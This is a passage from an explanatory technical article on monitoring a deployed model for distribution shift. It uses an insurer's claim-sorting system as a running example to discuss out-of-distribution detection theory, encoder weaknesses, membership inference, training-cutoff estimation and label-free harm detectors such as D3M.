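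When DINOv2 first removed images from other domains and a trained classifier then checked the rest, the miss rate fell to about 3% for other domains but stayed around 64% for new classes. If text behaves similarly, a general encoder will easily find the insurer's stray job applications but miss most of the scooter fires.

### What learnability theory allows

Better methods may overcome some of these failures, but learnability theory sets limits on what any detector that learns only from familiar inputs can guarantee. Detection is "learnable" if, with enough examples, the detector's error gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error, for every pair of familiar and new distributions that the assumptions allow.

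When familiar and new inputs overlap, detection can't be learned in general. Building on a 2022 conference paper, Fang and colleagues prove that removing the overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable if the detector can accept infinitely many different inputs and belongs to a family of limited complexity, as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size do.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* extends this to detectors of any complexity, even when the number of examples they need may vary from one distribution to another. Suppose each message is a single number and the detector learns from 1,000 familiar ones scattered between 0 and 1. Familiar messages might fill the whole interval, or they might take only a billion separate values, with new messages falling in the gaps between them. The 1,000 examples look the same in both cases, so a detector that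 rejects values in the gaps to catch new messages in the second case would also reject familiar messages in the first.

According to the paper, if a share α of inputs is new, no rule can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α). At the insurer α is 1%, so no rule can guarantee an average error below 0.99%, and a monitor that labels every message familiar already achieves 1%.

Stronger assumptions make detection possible. Suppose every new input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a familiar example and reject everything else. It never accepts a new input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as its examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the paper proves that, for any given accuracy, a fixed number of examples is enough.

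Detecting new inputs that lie close to familiar ones can also be learnable, if the distribution of either the new or the familiar inputs is smooth enough. For instance, if the density of new inputs can change only gradually, it can't be high right next to the familiar region, so a detector that accepts a small neighbourhood around each familiar example will miss few new inputs.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite, the distributions don't overlap and the detector can represent almost any rule. Messages of up to 500 characters meet the first condition. But a detector could learn in this sense by accepting only messages identical to its examples. It would then reject almost every new message, because customers almost never write the same message twice.

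These theorems show that a detector's success depends on assumptions about what new inputs look like. The insurer knows of no τ that separates scooter fires from other fires, and an encoder's documentation won't provide one. Because the theorems concern the worst case, they don't predict how often a detector will fail on real data.

### Likelihoods from generative models

A generative model does not rely on the narrow list of classes. It learns p(x), the distribution of familiar inputs, and a detector can flag any input that the model assigns a low likelihood. The insurer could try this with a small open language model, since such a model assigns a probability to any text.

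Li and colleagues object that a detector needs more than p(x) to decide whether an input is new. It should compare p(x | new) with p(x), but p(x | new) is unknown.

Their example shows that a better model of the familiar inputs can be worse at detecting new ones. The familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the new inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives low likelihoods to values far from 0 in either direction, and using those likelihoods to detect new inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only large positive values would work better, because the new inputs tend to lie to the right. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, has an AUROC of 0.92 because it gives lower likelihoods to larger values.

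The same thing happened with real images. Deliberately distorting a statistical model of ImageNet features made its likelihoods fit familiar images less well but detect new ones better. The researchers also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It was reasonably good at detecting photographs of plants and animals as new but failed badly on textures, many of which it could reconstruct accurately from noisy copies without having trained on them.

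Likelihoods also reflect details that don't matter to the user. If the familiar data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs are spread evenly over 1,000 breeds and the cats over 10, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that distinguishes the breeds will rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat, which doesn't help someone trying to detect animals that are neither. Similarly, a language model could give a badly spelled message about a burst pipe a lower likelihood than a fluent account of a scooter fire, even if the familiar data include burst pipes but no scooter fires.

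### "Covered" and "not covered"

Text encoders can also miss differences in meaning, such as negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth placed the two equally close. With bge-small-en-v1.5, which Liu and colleagues used to look for attempts to copy a model, the similarity was 0.95 for the negation and 0.89 for the paraphrase.

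Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 1. In about 23% of pairs rated 0.8 or higher, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence. This rose to 52% for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. Encoders seem to give most weight to the topic, which suits a search engine but not every monitor.

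Suppose the insurer often hears from tenants whose landlord has a policy with another company. They used to write, "The landlord's insurer says the damage is covered." Then that company changes its rules, and they start writing, "The landlord's insurer says the damage is not covered." The insurer may now have to pay the whole bill, and may want a new category for such disputes. But if these messages are like the polar bear sentences, the new ones will be closer to the old ones than two tenants' accounts of the same decision are to each other, so a score based on distance will not flag them.

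An encoder can respond to the word "not", but much less than to a change of topic. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in the text encoder of a model that matches pictures with text, adding "not" moved an embedding by 31% of its length, and in a broadly similar direction for different concepts. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that in one model for sound and text, negating a concept moved the embedding only 12% as far as replacing the concept.

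A two-sample test may detect a small movement if it is consistent. If hundreds of tenants start writing "not covered" instead of "covered", a classifier that compares old and new messages might learn the direction in which the messages moved. Counting messages that contain "not covered" would be much more sensitive, but like the fixed labels in ProxyDrift, it works only if someone anticipates the change.

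Encoders also often miss differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the encoders placed the question closer to the correct answer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With four-digit numbers, they did no better than chance.

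This task requires an encoder to relate each number to the phrase "over 15%" as well as tell the two numbers apart, so an encoder could fail it and still place the two answers some distance from each other. Even so, the result suggests that embeddings may not reveal a rise in typical claims from £1,200 to £9,500. The insurer can avoid the problem by extracting the amounts with ordinary software and monitoring them as numbers.

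### Which limits apply to every detector

When a new input looks the same as a familiar one, no detector, including a person, can tell them apart. If a customer writes only "There was a fire in my hallway", nobody can know from the message whether a scooter caused it.

The other impossibility results apply to any detector, however sophisticated, that learns only from familiar examples. They don't apply to a claims handler who has heard of scooter batteries, or to a language model whose training data described them, because both have information beyond those examples.

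A detector that uses only an encoder's embeddings cannot recover information the encoder discards. If two kinds of message receive identical embeddings, the detector cannot tell them apart, however many messages its window contains. More messages can help when the embeddings are close but not identical.

The overlap between dogs and cats, the confusion of doubt with novelty, and domain feature collapse mainly affect detectors built on classifiers with a narrow list of classes. Choosing the right directions is a problem even when the encoder had broad training, because any distance in an embedding space has to weight the directions somehow. A two-sample classifier can learn which directions matter from the new messages in the current window, if there are enough of them.

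### Broader models

The DINOv2 results show that a broad encoder helps a lot with far novelty but little with near novelty. Models that match images with text, such as CLIP, do better on near novelty because they can compare an image with the names of the known classes. Tamang and colleagues adapt a copy of CLIP to the known classes with a few labelled examples. Their detector, MM-Log, adds the similarities between an image and the class names across the original and adapted versions. An unfamiliar image that wrongly matches a known class in the adapted version must therefore also match a class name in the original to get a high total.

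With ImageNet as the familiar data, MM-Log had an average AUROC of 0.96 and a miss rate of 19% on far collections, compared with 0.89 and 41% on near ones. On NINCO, the hardest near collection, it missed 59%. MM-Log did better than most rival methods in the comparison, but it can't be the insurer's only safeguard because it misses most of the hardest new inputs. The insurer could also use it only for customers' photographs of the damage, because it works on images.

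Some newer detectors need little familiar data. The Vendi Novelty Score of Pasarkar and Dieng measures how much an input would add to the diversity of the training set, and it performed about as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it. The insurer could substitute its own reference sample for the training data, but the score also requires the classifier's internal features, which a hosted model doesn't provide.

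### Asking for "none of these"

The insurer could add a seventh option, "none of these", to the model's instructions. When Li and colleagues added a similar option to an image classifier, it worked only for new inputs that resembled the examples of "other" in the classifier's training. They trained the classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like keyboards and porcupines.

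A language model doesn't need such examples, because it has learned what "none of these" means from ordinary text. Results with CLIP suggest that a "none of these" option can help, but that how well it works depends on the wording. Tamang and colleagues found that CLIPN, a detector that uses negative prompts, missed 31% of far images, and they warn that such prompts may not transfer between datasets.

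The bigger problem with scooter fires is that "fire" is a reasonable answer. The model should choose "none of these" only if the insurer has defined "fire" narrowly enough to exclude battery fires, which would require the insurer to anticipate them.

The insurer can test the "none of these" option without waiting for new kinds of claim. It can remove hail from the list, give the model a few hundred old hail claims and count how often the model answers "none of these" rather than "water damage". Repeating this for each category gives a rough estimate of how well the option detects new kinds of claim that resemble existing ones. Running ordinary messages with the full list shows how often the model chooses the option wrongly.

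The insurer can avoid the list by asking an open question. If it asks the model to name the cause of the damage in two or three words, "scooter battery" might appear 20 times this week and never in an ordinary week. If such messages were equally common in both weeks, a 20 to 0 split would happen only about once in a million times. This is strong evidence even if the insurer checks 2,000 phrases, because the ordinary messages no longer obscure the new ones. The method depends on the model mentioning the scooter and using consistent wording. If it answers "electrical fault" half the time, the signal is weaker. A vendor update could also change the wording of every answer.

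### Reading the messages

People can also look for new kinds of claim directly. Suppose the insurer sorts each week's 2,000 messages into 50 clusters by their embeddings, and a handler reads three messages from each, 150 in all. If the scooter fires form their own cluster, the handler will read three of them. If the encoder places them in one large cluster with the 200 ordinary fire claims, the handler has only a 25% chance of reading at least one.

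Reading 150 messages at random would find at least one scooter fire 79% of the time, regardless of the encoder. Reading by cluster works better than this only when the encoder separates the new kind of message from the rest. The insurer can't know beforehand whether it will, so it makes sense to divide the reading between the two methods.

The handler must also recognise the claim as something new. One scooter fire may look like an odd fire claim, but two or three suggest a pattern. If the same person reads 100 random messages a week, they have about a 91% chance of seeing at least two scooter fires within four weeks. If four people share the reading equally, each has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least two, so they need to tell each other about the odd claims they see.

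## What the model's answers reveal about its training data

A model's own behaviour might reveal shift from its training data, which comparing messages with other messages cannot do. Researchers have tried to infer from a model's outputs which texts it learned from, the mix of groups in its training data and the date those data end. The end date is probably the most useful of these to a deployer.

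### Perplexity

Confidence in an answer is a poor sign of familiarity, as the scooter fires showed. Perplexity is more direct because it measures how well the model predicts the message itself. If the model gives the n tokens of a message the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens in "My car was stolen" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. This is the same perplexity as choosing each token from ten equally likely options. "Scooter battery exploded indoors", with token probabilities of 0.0001, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02, has a perplexity of 100.

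This requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in the insurer's own messages. The insurer can compute them if the model's weights are downloadable, but can't get them from a service that returns probabilities only for the tokens of the answer. Probabilities from a separate open model would reflect that model's training data instead.

Perplexity is hard to interpret even when it comes from the right model. "My car was stolen" would have low perplexity even if it had never appeared in the training data, because each word is an ordinary continuation of the words before it.

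In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how little training on a particular text adds to the probability a model already gives it. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes its training data, and swapped in 7,814 documents of their own. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair matched in source, length and difficulty. They then compared the resulting model with the developer's released model, which had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order. For documents new to the model, one exposure raised the average log probability by 0.0221 per token. That lowers a perplexity of 10 to about 9.8, while the two four-token messages above differ by a factor of ten.

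Repetition has a much larger effect. In the same experiment, 32 copies of a scientific paper raised its log probability by 0.73 per token, enough to halve the perplexity. If thousands of websites reproduce the declaration at the end of a standard claim form, the model may memorise it and assign a low perplexity to a message that quotes it, even when the training data contained no claims of that kind.

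The vendor's later instruction tuning changes the probabilities again. When Banaei and colleagues applied the developer's own tuning recipe to both models, 89% of the average effect remained. But the effects on individual documents before and after tuning had a correlation of only 0.32, so the documents that stood out were often different.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a given text was in a model's training set. Its methods are called attacks because they can expose private data. The simplest one calculates the text's perplexity and classifies the text as training data if the perplexity is below a threshold. Others correct for how predictable the text is, for example by comparing its perplexity under the model with its perplexity under a second model that never trained on it.

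A popular test set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as texts the models had seen and articles from 2023 onwards as texts they had not. Early results looked strong, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a classifier could separate such groups without using the language model. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the classifier that Das, Zhang and Tramèr used on WikiMIA only counted words, and it recognised 94.7% of the older articles while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones.

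An attack that tests whether a text was in the training data could score well by recognising when the text was written. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) reports that deleting the years from the articles lowered the AUROC of one leading attack from 0.82 to 0.59. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between training and non-training examples in most of the recent test sets it examined.

Wang and colleagues removed the difference in distribution between seen and unseen texts by stopping partway through training. Developers shuffle their training data, so the texts a half-trained model has already processed come from the same distribution as those still to come. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks distinguished processed texts from unprocessed ones significantly better than guessing.

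In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results with 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality. The best attacks averaged an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for plain perplexity. Much of this performance came from purpose-made sets of maths problems. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on those problems and 0.59 on everything else.

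In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether these attacks were just too weak. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and used an attack that compares the target model with many reference models, some trained on the text in question and some not. For models trained for one pass on the usual amount of data for their size, the AUROC stayed below 0.70 and was 0.55 for the largest. It rose to 0.80 for one model after ten passes over the same data, but vendors rarely repeat most of their data that often.

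Banaei and colleagues had an even better reference, a model that differed from the target almost only in the inserted documents. Nobody outside such an experiment has a reference this good. Their AUROC was 0.77, but with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, they caught only 3.8% of the seen ones.

An outsider also has no way to set the threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can know an attack's false alarm rate without texts that the vendor might equally well have included in the training data but didn't. The insurer has the same difficulty setting a threshold for the model's average confidence.

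### One text or a whole domain

The insurer would learn little from even a perfect membership test. Its messages are private and mostly newer than the model, so none of them was in the training set unless the vendor trains on customers' data. The insurer needs to know whether the training data included enough similar text, such as text in the shorthand that garages use.

The OLMo 2 experiment suggests that training on similar documents (coverage) can raise a document's log probability more than training on the document itself (membership). Scientific papers from the arXiv repository made up 90% of the inserted text. Other arXiv papers that the model never saw still gained 0.042 per token in log probability, apparently because it had trained on similar ones. The inserted papers gained only 0.023 more.

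Unseen text can look like training data if it is similar to it, which is a serious problem for membership inference. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials. But a monitor for distribution shift is meant to detect this effect.

The gain could be measured only by comparing two nearly identical models, one of which was trained on the extra papers. The insurer has only one model, so it can't make this comparison. If garage messages have a high perplexity, the vendor's data may have contained few of them, or the messages may be hard to predict, since even a mechanic used to the shorthand couldn't guess which car part comes next.

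The insurer gets 600 garage messages a week, but averaging over more messages would not settle the question, because it would not remove a difference in difficulty between garage messages and customers' messages. Pooling does help when the comparison is fair. With the near-identical reference, 13 matched pairs of documents gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

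### Auditing the mix of training data

Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, came closer to what a monitor needs. Their audit detects whether a training set contains too little data about one demographic group, and it only requires sending inputs to the model and reading the outputs. It works as follows:

1. The auditor decides what mix the training data ought to have, such as half men and half women, and trains two models of the audited kind on separate samples with that mix.
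2. A simple classifier learns to guess which of the two models produced a batch of answers, using only the average accuracy of the batch.
3. The auditor records how much better the classifier guesses on men's data than on women's, and repeats the whole procedure to see how large this gap gets by chance.
4. The auditor then substitutes the audited model for one of the two and measures the gap again. If it exceeds 90% of the earlier gaps, the audit raises an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 10%.

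The method relies on overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on inputs close to its training examples. A model trained only on men's data will do slightly better on men, and slightly worse on women, than a model trained on balanced data. The classifier's guesses are then wrong in opposite directions for the two groups.

When one group was missing entirely from the training data, the audit had an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00 across four datasets. In one test, a model trained only on men's census records predicted income about equally accurately for both sexes. Comparing its accuracy for men and women detected the missing data with an AUROC of 0.61, while the audit reached 0.99. But for a face classifier trained only on images of white people, the simple comparison reached nearly 1.00 and the audit 0.80.

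Milder under-representation is much harder to detect. Here the right share for the group would have been 50%:

| Group's share of training data | AUROC, income prediction | AUROC, drug dosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The auditor needed labelled examples with the right mix, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the computing power to train copies of the model. Juarez and colleagues also assumed that the auditor knew the size of the training set, although they found that this assumption could be relaxed.

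If the insurer had bought a small specialist classifier and knew how the vendor had built it, the insurer could test whether garage messages were under-represented in the training data compared with its own mix of messages. This would test for one kind of shift from training, and it wouldn't contradict the earlier proof because it uses the model's answers as well as the messages. To do the same for the hosted language model, the insurer would have to train comparable models on trillions of tokens, which isn't feasible.

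Researchers have extended the idea to language models, but for fine-tuning data. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes two methods. One generates many texts with the fine-tuned model and counts how often a property appears in them, such as the share of medical questions about women. The other trains comparison models on datasets with known shares to measure how the share affects word frequencies in their output. A follow-up, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), presents alignment training as a defence against such attacks, so the counts may be less reliable for models that have had it.

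If a vendor had fine-tuned a model on claim messages, the insurer could try the first method by generating 1,000 claims and counting how many came from garages. With a general-purpose model, the wording of the request would again affect the result too much.

### When the model's knowledge ends

Dates are easier to investigate, because a deployer can ask questions whose answers nobody could have known before the event. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) put 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models, then used an algorithm to find sudden drops in the series of scores.

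xAI's Grok 4 first scored lower on news from November 2024, its stated cutoff. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its answers were much worse for events after September 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 for news from February 2023, and to 0.05 for news from December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Its answers about events in the nearly two years before that cutoff were noticeably worse than its answers about earlier events.

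The date when a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on questions about the period after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. On the news questions, the same model kept some knowledge until September 2023. The two tests used different kinds of questions, which may explain part of the gap, but a deployer can't assume that one date holds for every topic.

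Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help. In the news study, Grok 4 gave a cutoff about a year too early. GPT-5 answered 76% of the economic questions correctly but chose "I know this value" for only 38%. When it indicated that it didn't know the value, its answer was still correct 61% of the time.

A model's stated cutoff can also be too early. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may know about events up to a few months after that date. The release date is a firmer limit, as long as the vendor doesn't add newer information to the system prompt.

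### Flagging later events

The insurer can measure the cutoff for its own subject. For each quarter of the past few years, it could write 20 multiple-choice questions about product recalls, named storms and changes in compensation rules. Multiple choice without an "I don't know" option avoids refusals, which can hide what a model knows.

Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly for quarters its training data covers and guesses among four answers for the others. Out of 20 questions per quarter, it should get about 16 right for a covered quarter and 5 for an uncovered one. If the insurer treats a quarter as covered when the model gets at least 11 right, it will misjudge any given quarter less than once in 200 times. If accuracy declines gradually across quarters, the end of coverage will be harder to date.

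Next, the insurer needs a list of things that appeared after the cutoff, such as recalled batteries, new scooter models and new rules, with the date of each. Ordinary software can flag any message that mentions one. The message's date doesn't help, because every message the insurer receives now was sent after the cutoff. The software won't flag claims from recent hailstorms, but the model can probably sort those correctly anyway.

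Handlers can find out whether the flag matters by checking 100 flagged messages. If accuracy is still the usual 94%, they should find about six mistakes, and they would find fifteen or more by chance only about one time in a thousand. Finding that many would give the insurer a reason to explain the new products or rules in its instructions to the model.

The list is necessary because the model's confidence is not a reliable sign that its answers are current. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones. Measures such as entropy did not distinguish the two. A classifier that used the models' internal values could, but a hosted service doesn't provide those values.

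Language also changes in ways that no list of events captures. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models predict text less well the further its date is from that of their training data, and that the decline is greater for text written after the training data than for text written before it. The decline is smooth, so the insurer should expect a model it keeps for years to become less suited to its messages gradually, with no particular week when this begins.

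### Checks against open training data

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia using monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited pages from 2016 to 2023. It measures the model's perplexity on each month's versions and takes the month with the lowest perplexity as the cutoff. Perplexity works better here than in membership inference because successive versions of a page are almost equally hard to predict, so the remaining differences depend more on which version the model was trained on. Such estimates can be checked against the training data when that data is open.

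They then searched the models' training data for copies of the same pages. Models trained on the Pile, a public collection with a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020, had the lowest perplexity on versions from that month. Models trained on RedPajama, which included a snapshot from March 2023, had the lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, because more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama was older than the snapshot and came from general web pages. The developers of another model, FalconRW, had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model was still most familiar with versions from around January 2020 because other sites had copied them.

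An insurer that can download its model's weights could apply this method to dated versions of insurance regulations. It would need at least a hundred or so documents, because the estimates for Wikipedia became unreliable with only 50 pages a month.

The signals are worse at showing how much text of a given kind a model read. They work fairly well within one kind of text. For arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues found that the gain in log probability was almost proportional to the number of copies, from one to 32. They work poorly for comparisons between kinds. In Shi and colleagues' data, the model had read the sampled web pages nine times on average and one set of maths solutions little more than once, but the more effective attacks had an AUROC of 0.62 on the web pages and 0.90 on the maths. If an insurer ranked its types of message by such a score, the ranking would reflect their format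 more than the vendor's data.

The insurer may do better to search an open corpus directly. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, a tool that looks up any phrase in trillions of tokens, to make sure their unseen texts had little overlap with OLMo 2's training data. The insurer could look up "ADAS recal" and a few dozen other garage abbreviations in the same way. If they are rare in a large open corpus, they are probably rare in the vendor's data too, unless the vendor has bought records from garages. The model may still work out some of them from context, so handlers would need to check a sample of messages containing these abbreviations before the insurer changed anything.

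## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

A monitor that checks only the incoming messages raises the same alarm for harmful and harmless shifts, so the insurer cannot decide whether to act from the alarm alone. In the week of the hailstorm, hail claims replace about 8% of ordinary messages, so overall accuracy changes by 8% of the difference between the model's accuracy on hail claims and its usual 94%. If the model sorts 97% of hail claims correctly, overall accuracy rises by about a quarter of a percentage point. If it sorts only half of them correctly, overall accuracy falls by about 3.5 points, which is more than the 3 points the insurer tolerates.

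The size of an input shift limits how much it can harm overall accuracy. As long as the correct answers stay the same, accuracy cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old messages and the new ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses this inequality in its proofs. Scooter fires make up 1% of messages, so they can lower overall accuracy by at most 1 point, even if the model gets every one wrong. That shift is harmless when measured by overall accuracy, but sending 20 fire claims a week to the wrong team may matter a great deal to the insurer. If it does, the insurer needs a separate tolerance for fire claims.

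### When the correct answers change

Suppose the new rule about rain and hail-broken windows, which turns some water damage claims into hail claims, takes effect with new policy terms on 1 July. Each week 120 of the 2,000 messages describe such a case, and in June the model sorted all of them correctly. In July customers send the same kinds of message and the model gives the same answers, but its answers to those 120 are now wrong, so accuracy falls from 94% to 88%.

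No monitor that receives only inputs and outputs can detect this. As in the proof for shift from training, the probability of an alarm depends only on the distribution of the data the monitor receives, which here is the joint distribution of the messages X and the model's answers Ŷ. That distribution is the same in June and July, so an alarm is no more likely in July. Token probabilities and embeddings don't help, because they too depend only on the messages and the models that process them.

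A real change of terms might leave traces, such as customers quoting the new wording, but the insurer has better information because it wrote the terms. It can rewrite the model's instructions before 1 July and correct the affected answers in its evaluation set. If it doesn't correct the evaluation set, every later test will count answers that follow the old rule as correct.

A method that promises to detect harm without fresh correct answers therefore has to assume that the correct answers have not changed.

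### D3M

D3M makes this assumption in its theory. The method's full name is Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, and it rests on the idea that many different models could have done equally well on the training distribution. If those models also agree about the new inputs, the training data probably settle how to answer them. If they disagree, some of them must be wrong, and the deployed model may be one of those. D3M looks for such disagreement in three steps:

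1. Training. The developer builds the model with a special last layer. An ordinary last layer gives each category one score, but this one gives each category a bell curve of plausible scores. The model's answer ȳ is the category with the highest average probability over those curves.
2. Calibration. The developer takes m held-out examples from the training distribution, without their labels. For each example, the monitor draws scores from the bell curves, converts them to probabilities and picks a category at random according to those probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of the m examples for which the picked category differs from the model's answer. The monitor repeats this 5,000 times and keeps the highest rate. It then does the same for 1,000 sets of m examples, which gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
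3. Deployment. The monitor calculates the maximum disagreement rate for m current inputs in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the 1 − α quantile of the stored rates, where α is the intended false alarm rate.

If ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the category picked for input i in repetition k, the maximum disagreement rate is

φ = maxₖ (1/m) × (number of inputs i with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ)

Suppose m is 50, and in the most extreme of the 5,000 repetitions the picked categories differ from the model's answers on 13 messages. Then φ is 13/50, or 0.26. If 90% of the stored rates are below 0.24, the monitor raises an alarm at α = 0.10.

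The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. They ran a heart disease model on patients from other hospitals, and an image classifier on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to match the original test set as closely as possible. They also ran a cancer detector on microscope slides from the Camelyon17 collection, using a hospital absent from the detector's training data. The table gives the share of shifted samples that raised an alarm, with α at 0.10. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during monitoring, and the last column shows a form of MMD that learns its kernel.

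| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 | D3M, 50 | D3M, 200 | Detectron, 50 | MMD, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 5% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 69% |

The CIFAR-10.1 row shows that a test on inputs can miss a harmful shift as well as flag a harmless one. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that MMD almost never detected the shift, yet models do slightly worse on them.

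The researchers also tested the methods on a model that predicted death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Its performance barely changed in the years after its training period, and D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

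These results somewhat overstate how well D3M would work for a deployer. The researchers chose its settings partly by how well they detected the same shifts, which a deployer cannot do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also repeated runs until ten had a false alarm rate below 10% on fresh data from the training distribution, and counted only those ten. Even among those, detection rates varied a lot. With 50 heart patients, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

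D3M may also be closer to a simple confidence monitor than its theory suggests. With the setting used for all the data except Camelyon17, the expected disagreement rate is exactly 1 minus the average probability the model assigns to its own answers. Because the random picks for different inputs are independent, taking the highest of 5,000 repetitions mostly adds an allowance for chance. D3M would therefore miss a scooter fire that the model labels "fire" with 97% probability. In the theory, too, if a harmful shift does not raise the maximum disagreement above its level on the training distribution, the chance of detecting it stays close to the false alarm rate however many inputs the monitor collects.

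D3M needs no training data while it monitors, but only the vendor of a hosted model can carry out the first two steps, which are building in the special last layer and calibrating it on held-out data from the training distribution. Even with the vendor's help, rates from a general-purpose training set would reflect web pages and computer code rather than the insurer's claims. The vendor would help more by returning the draws and letting the insurer calibrate on its own acceptance sample.

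An insurer that can download the model's weights could also retrain only the last layer, as the researchers did for Camelyon17 when they kept the rest of an existing network fixed. The insurer could train the new layer on a few thousand correctly sorted messages and use it to sort its claims.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

Other methods need only the model's answers and some labels (correct answers supplied by people). In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong. The second model can be useful even if its predictions are poor, because it only has to rank risky inputs above safe ones.

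Suppose the insurer has 4,000 labelled messages from its acceptance period. It trains the error estimator on half of them and tests it on the other 2,000, of which the model got 120 (6%) wrong. The insurer sets the estimator's threshold so that at most a fifth of its flags are false. The estimator then flags 100 messages, of which 80 are real mistakes. So 5% of messages are flagged, and 1% are flagged falsely.

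Months later, the estimator flags 12% of messages. If false flags still make up no more than 1% of messages, at least 11% of the model's answers are wrong. The monitor compares this lower bound with the original error rate of 6%. A more sensitive version compares it with 4%, the share of messages in which the estimator correctly flagged a mistake during calibration.

The method guarantees a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but only if false flags do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues checked this condition in their own experiments and found that it held about half the time. When it failed, the rate of false flags usually rose by less than 1 percentage point. The rise could be larger for the insurer if the estimator had learned to flag short messages as likely errors and customers began dictating more of them, even if the model sorted those messages correctly.

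The guarantee also requires many labels. The researchers use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for chance in the calibration data. At 95% confidence, this adds about 3 points to the gap needed for an alarm for each of two rates estimated from 2,000 messages. With the insurer's 3-point tolerance, the gap must exceed 9 points, so neither version would raise an alarm in this example. With 20,000 calibration messages, the allowances shrink to about 1 point each, and the more sensitive version would eventually raise an alarm.

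In tests on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in tables of data, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers created these shifts by removing certain groups from the main model's training data and restoring them later. The estimator's own data apparently still included those groups, so it could learn that they were risky, but it would have no such examples of scooter fires. On American census data from other states and later years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

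### Combining real labels with a second model's

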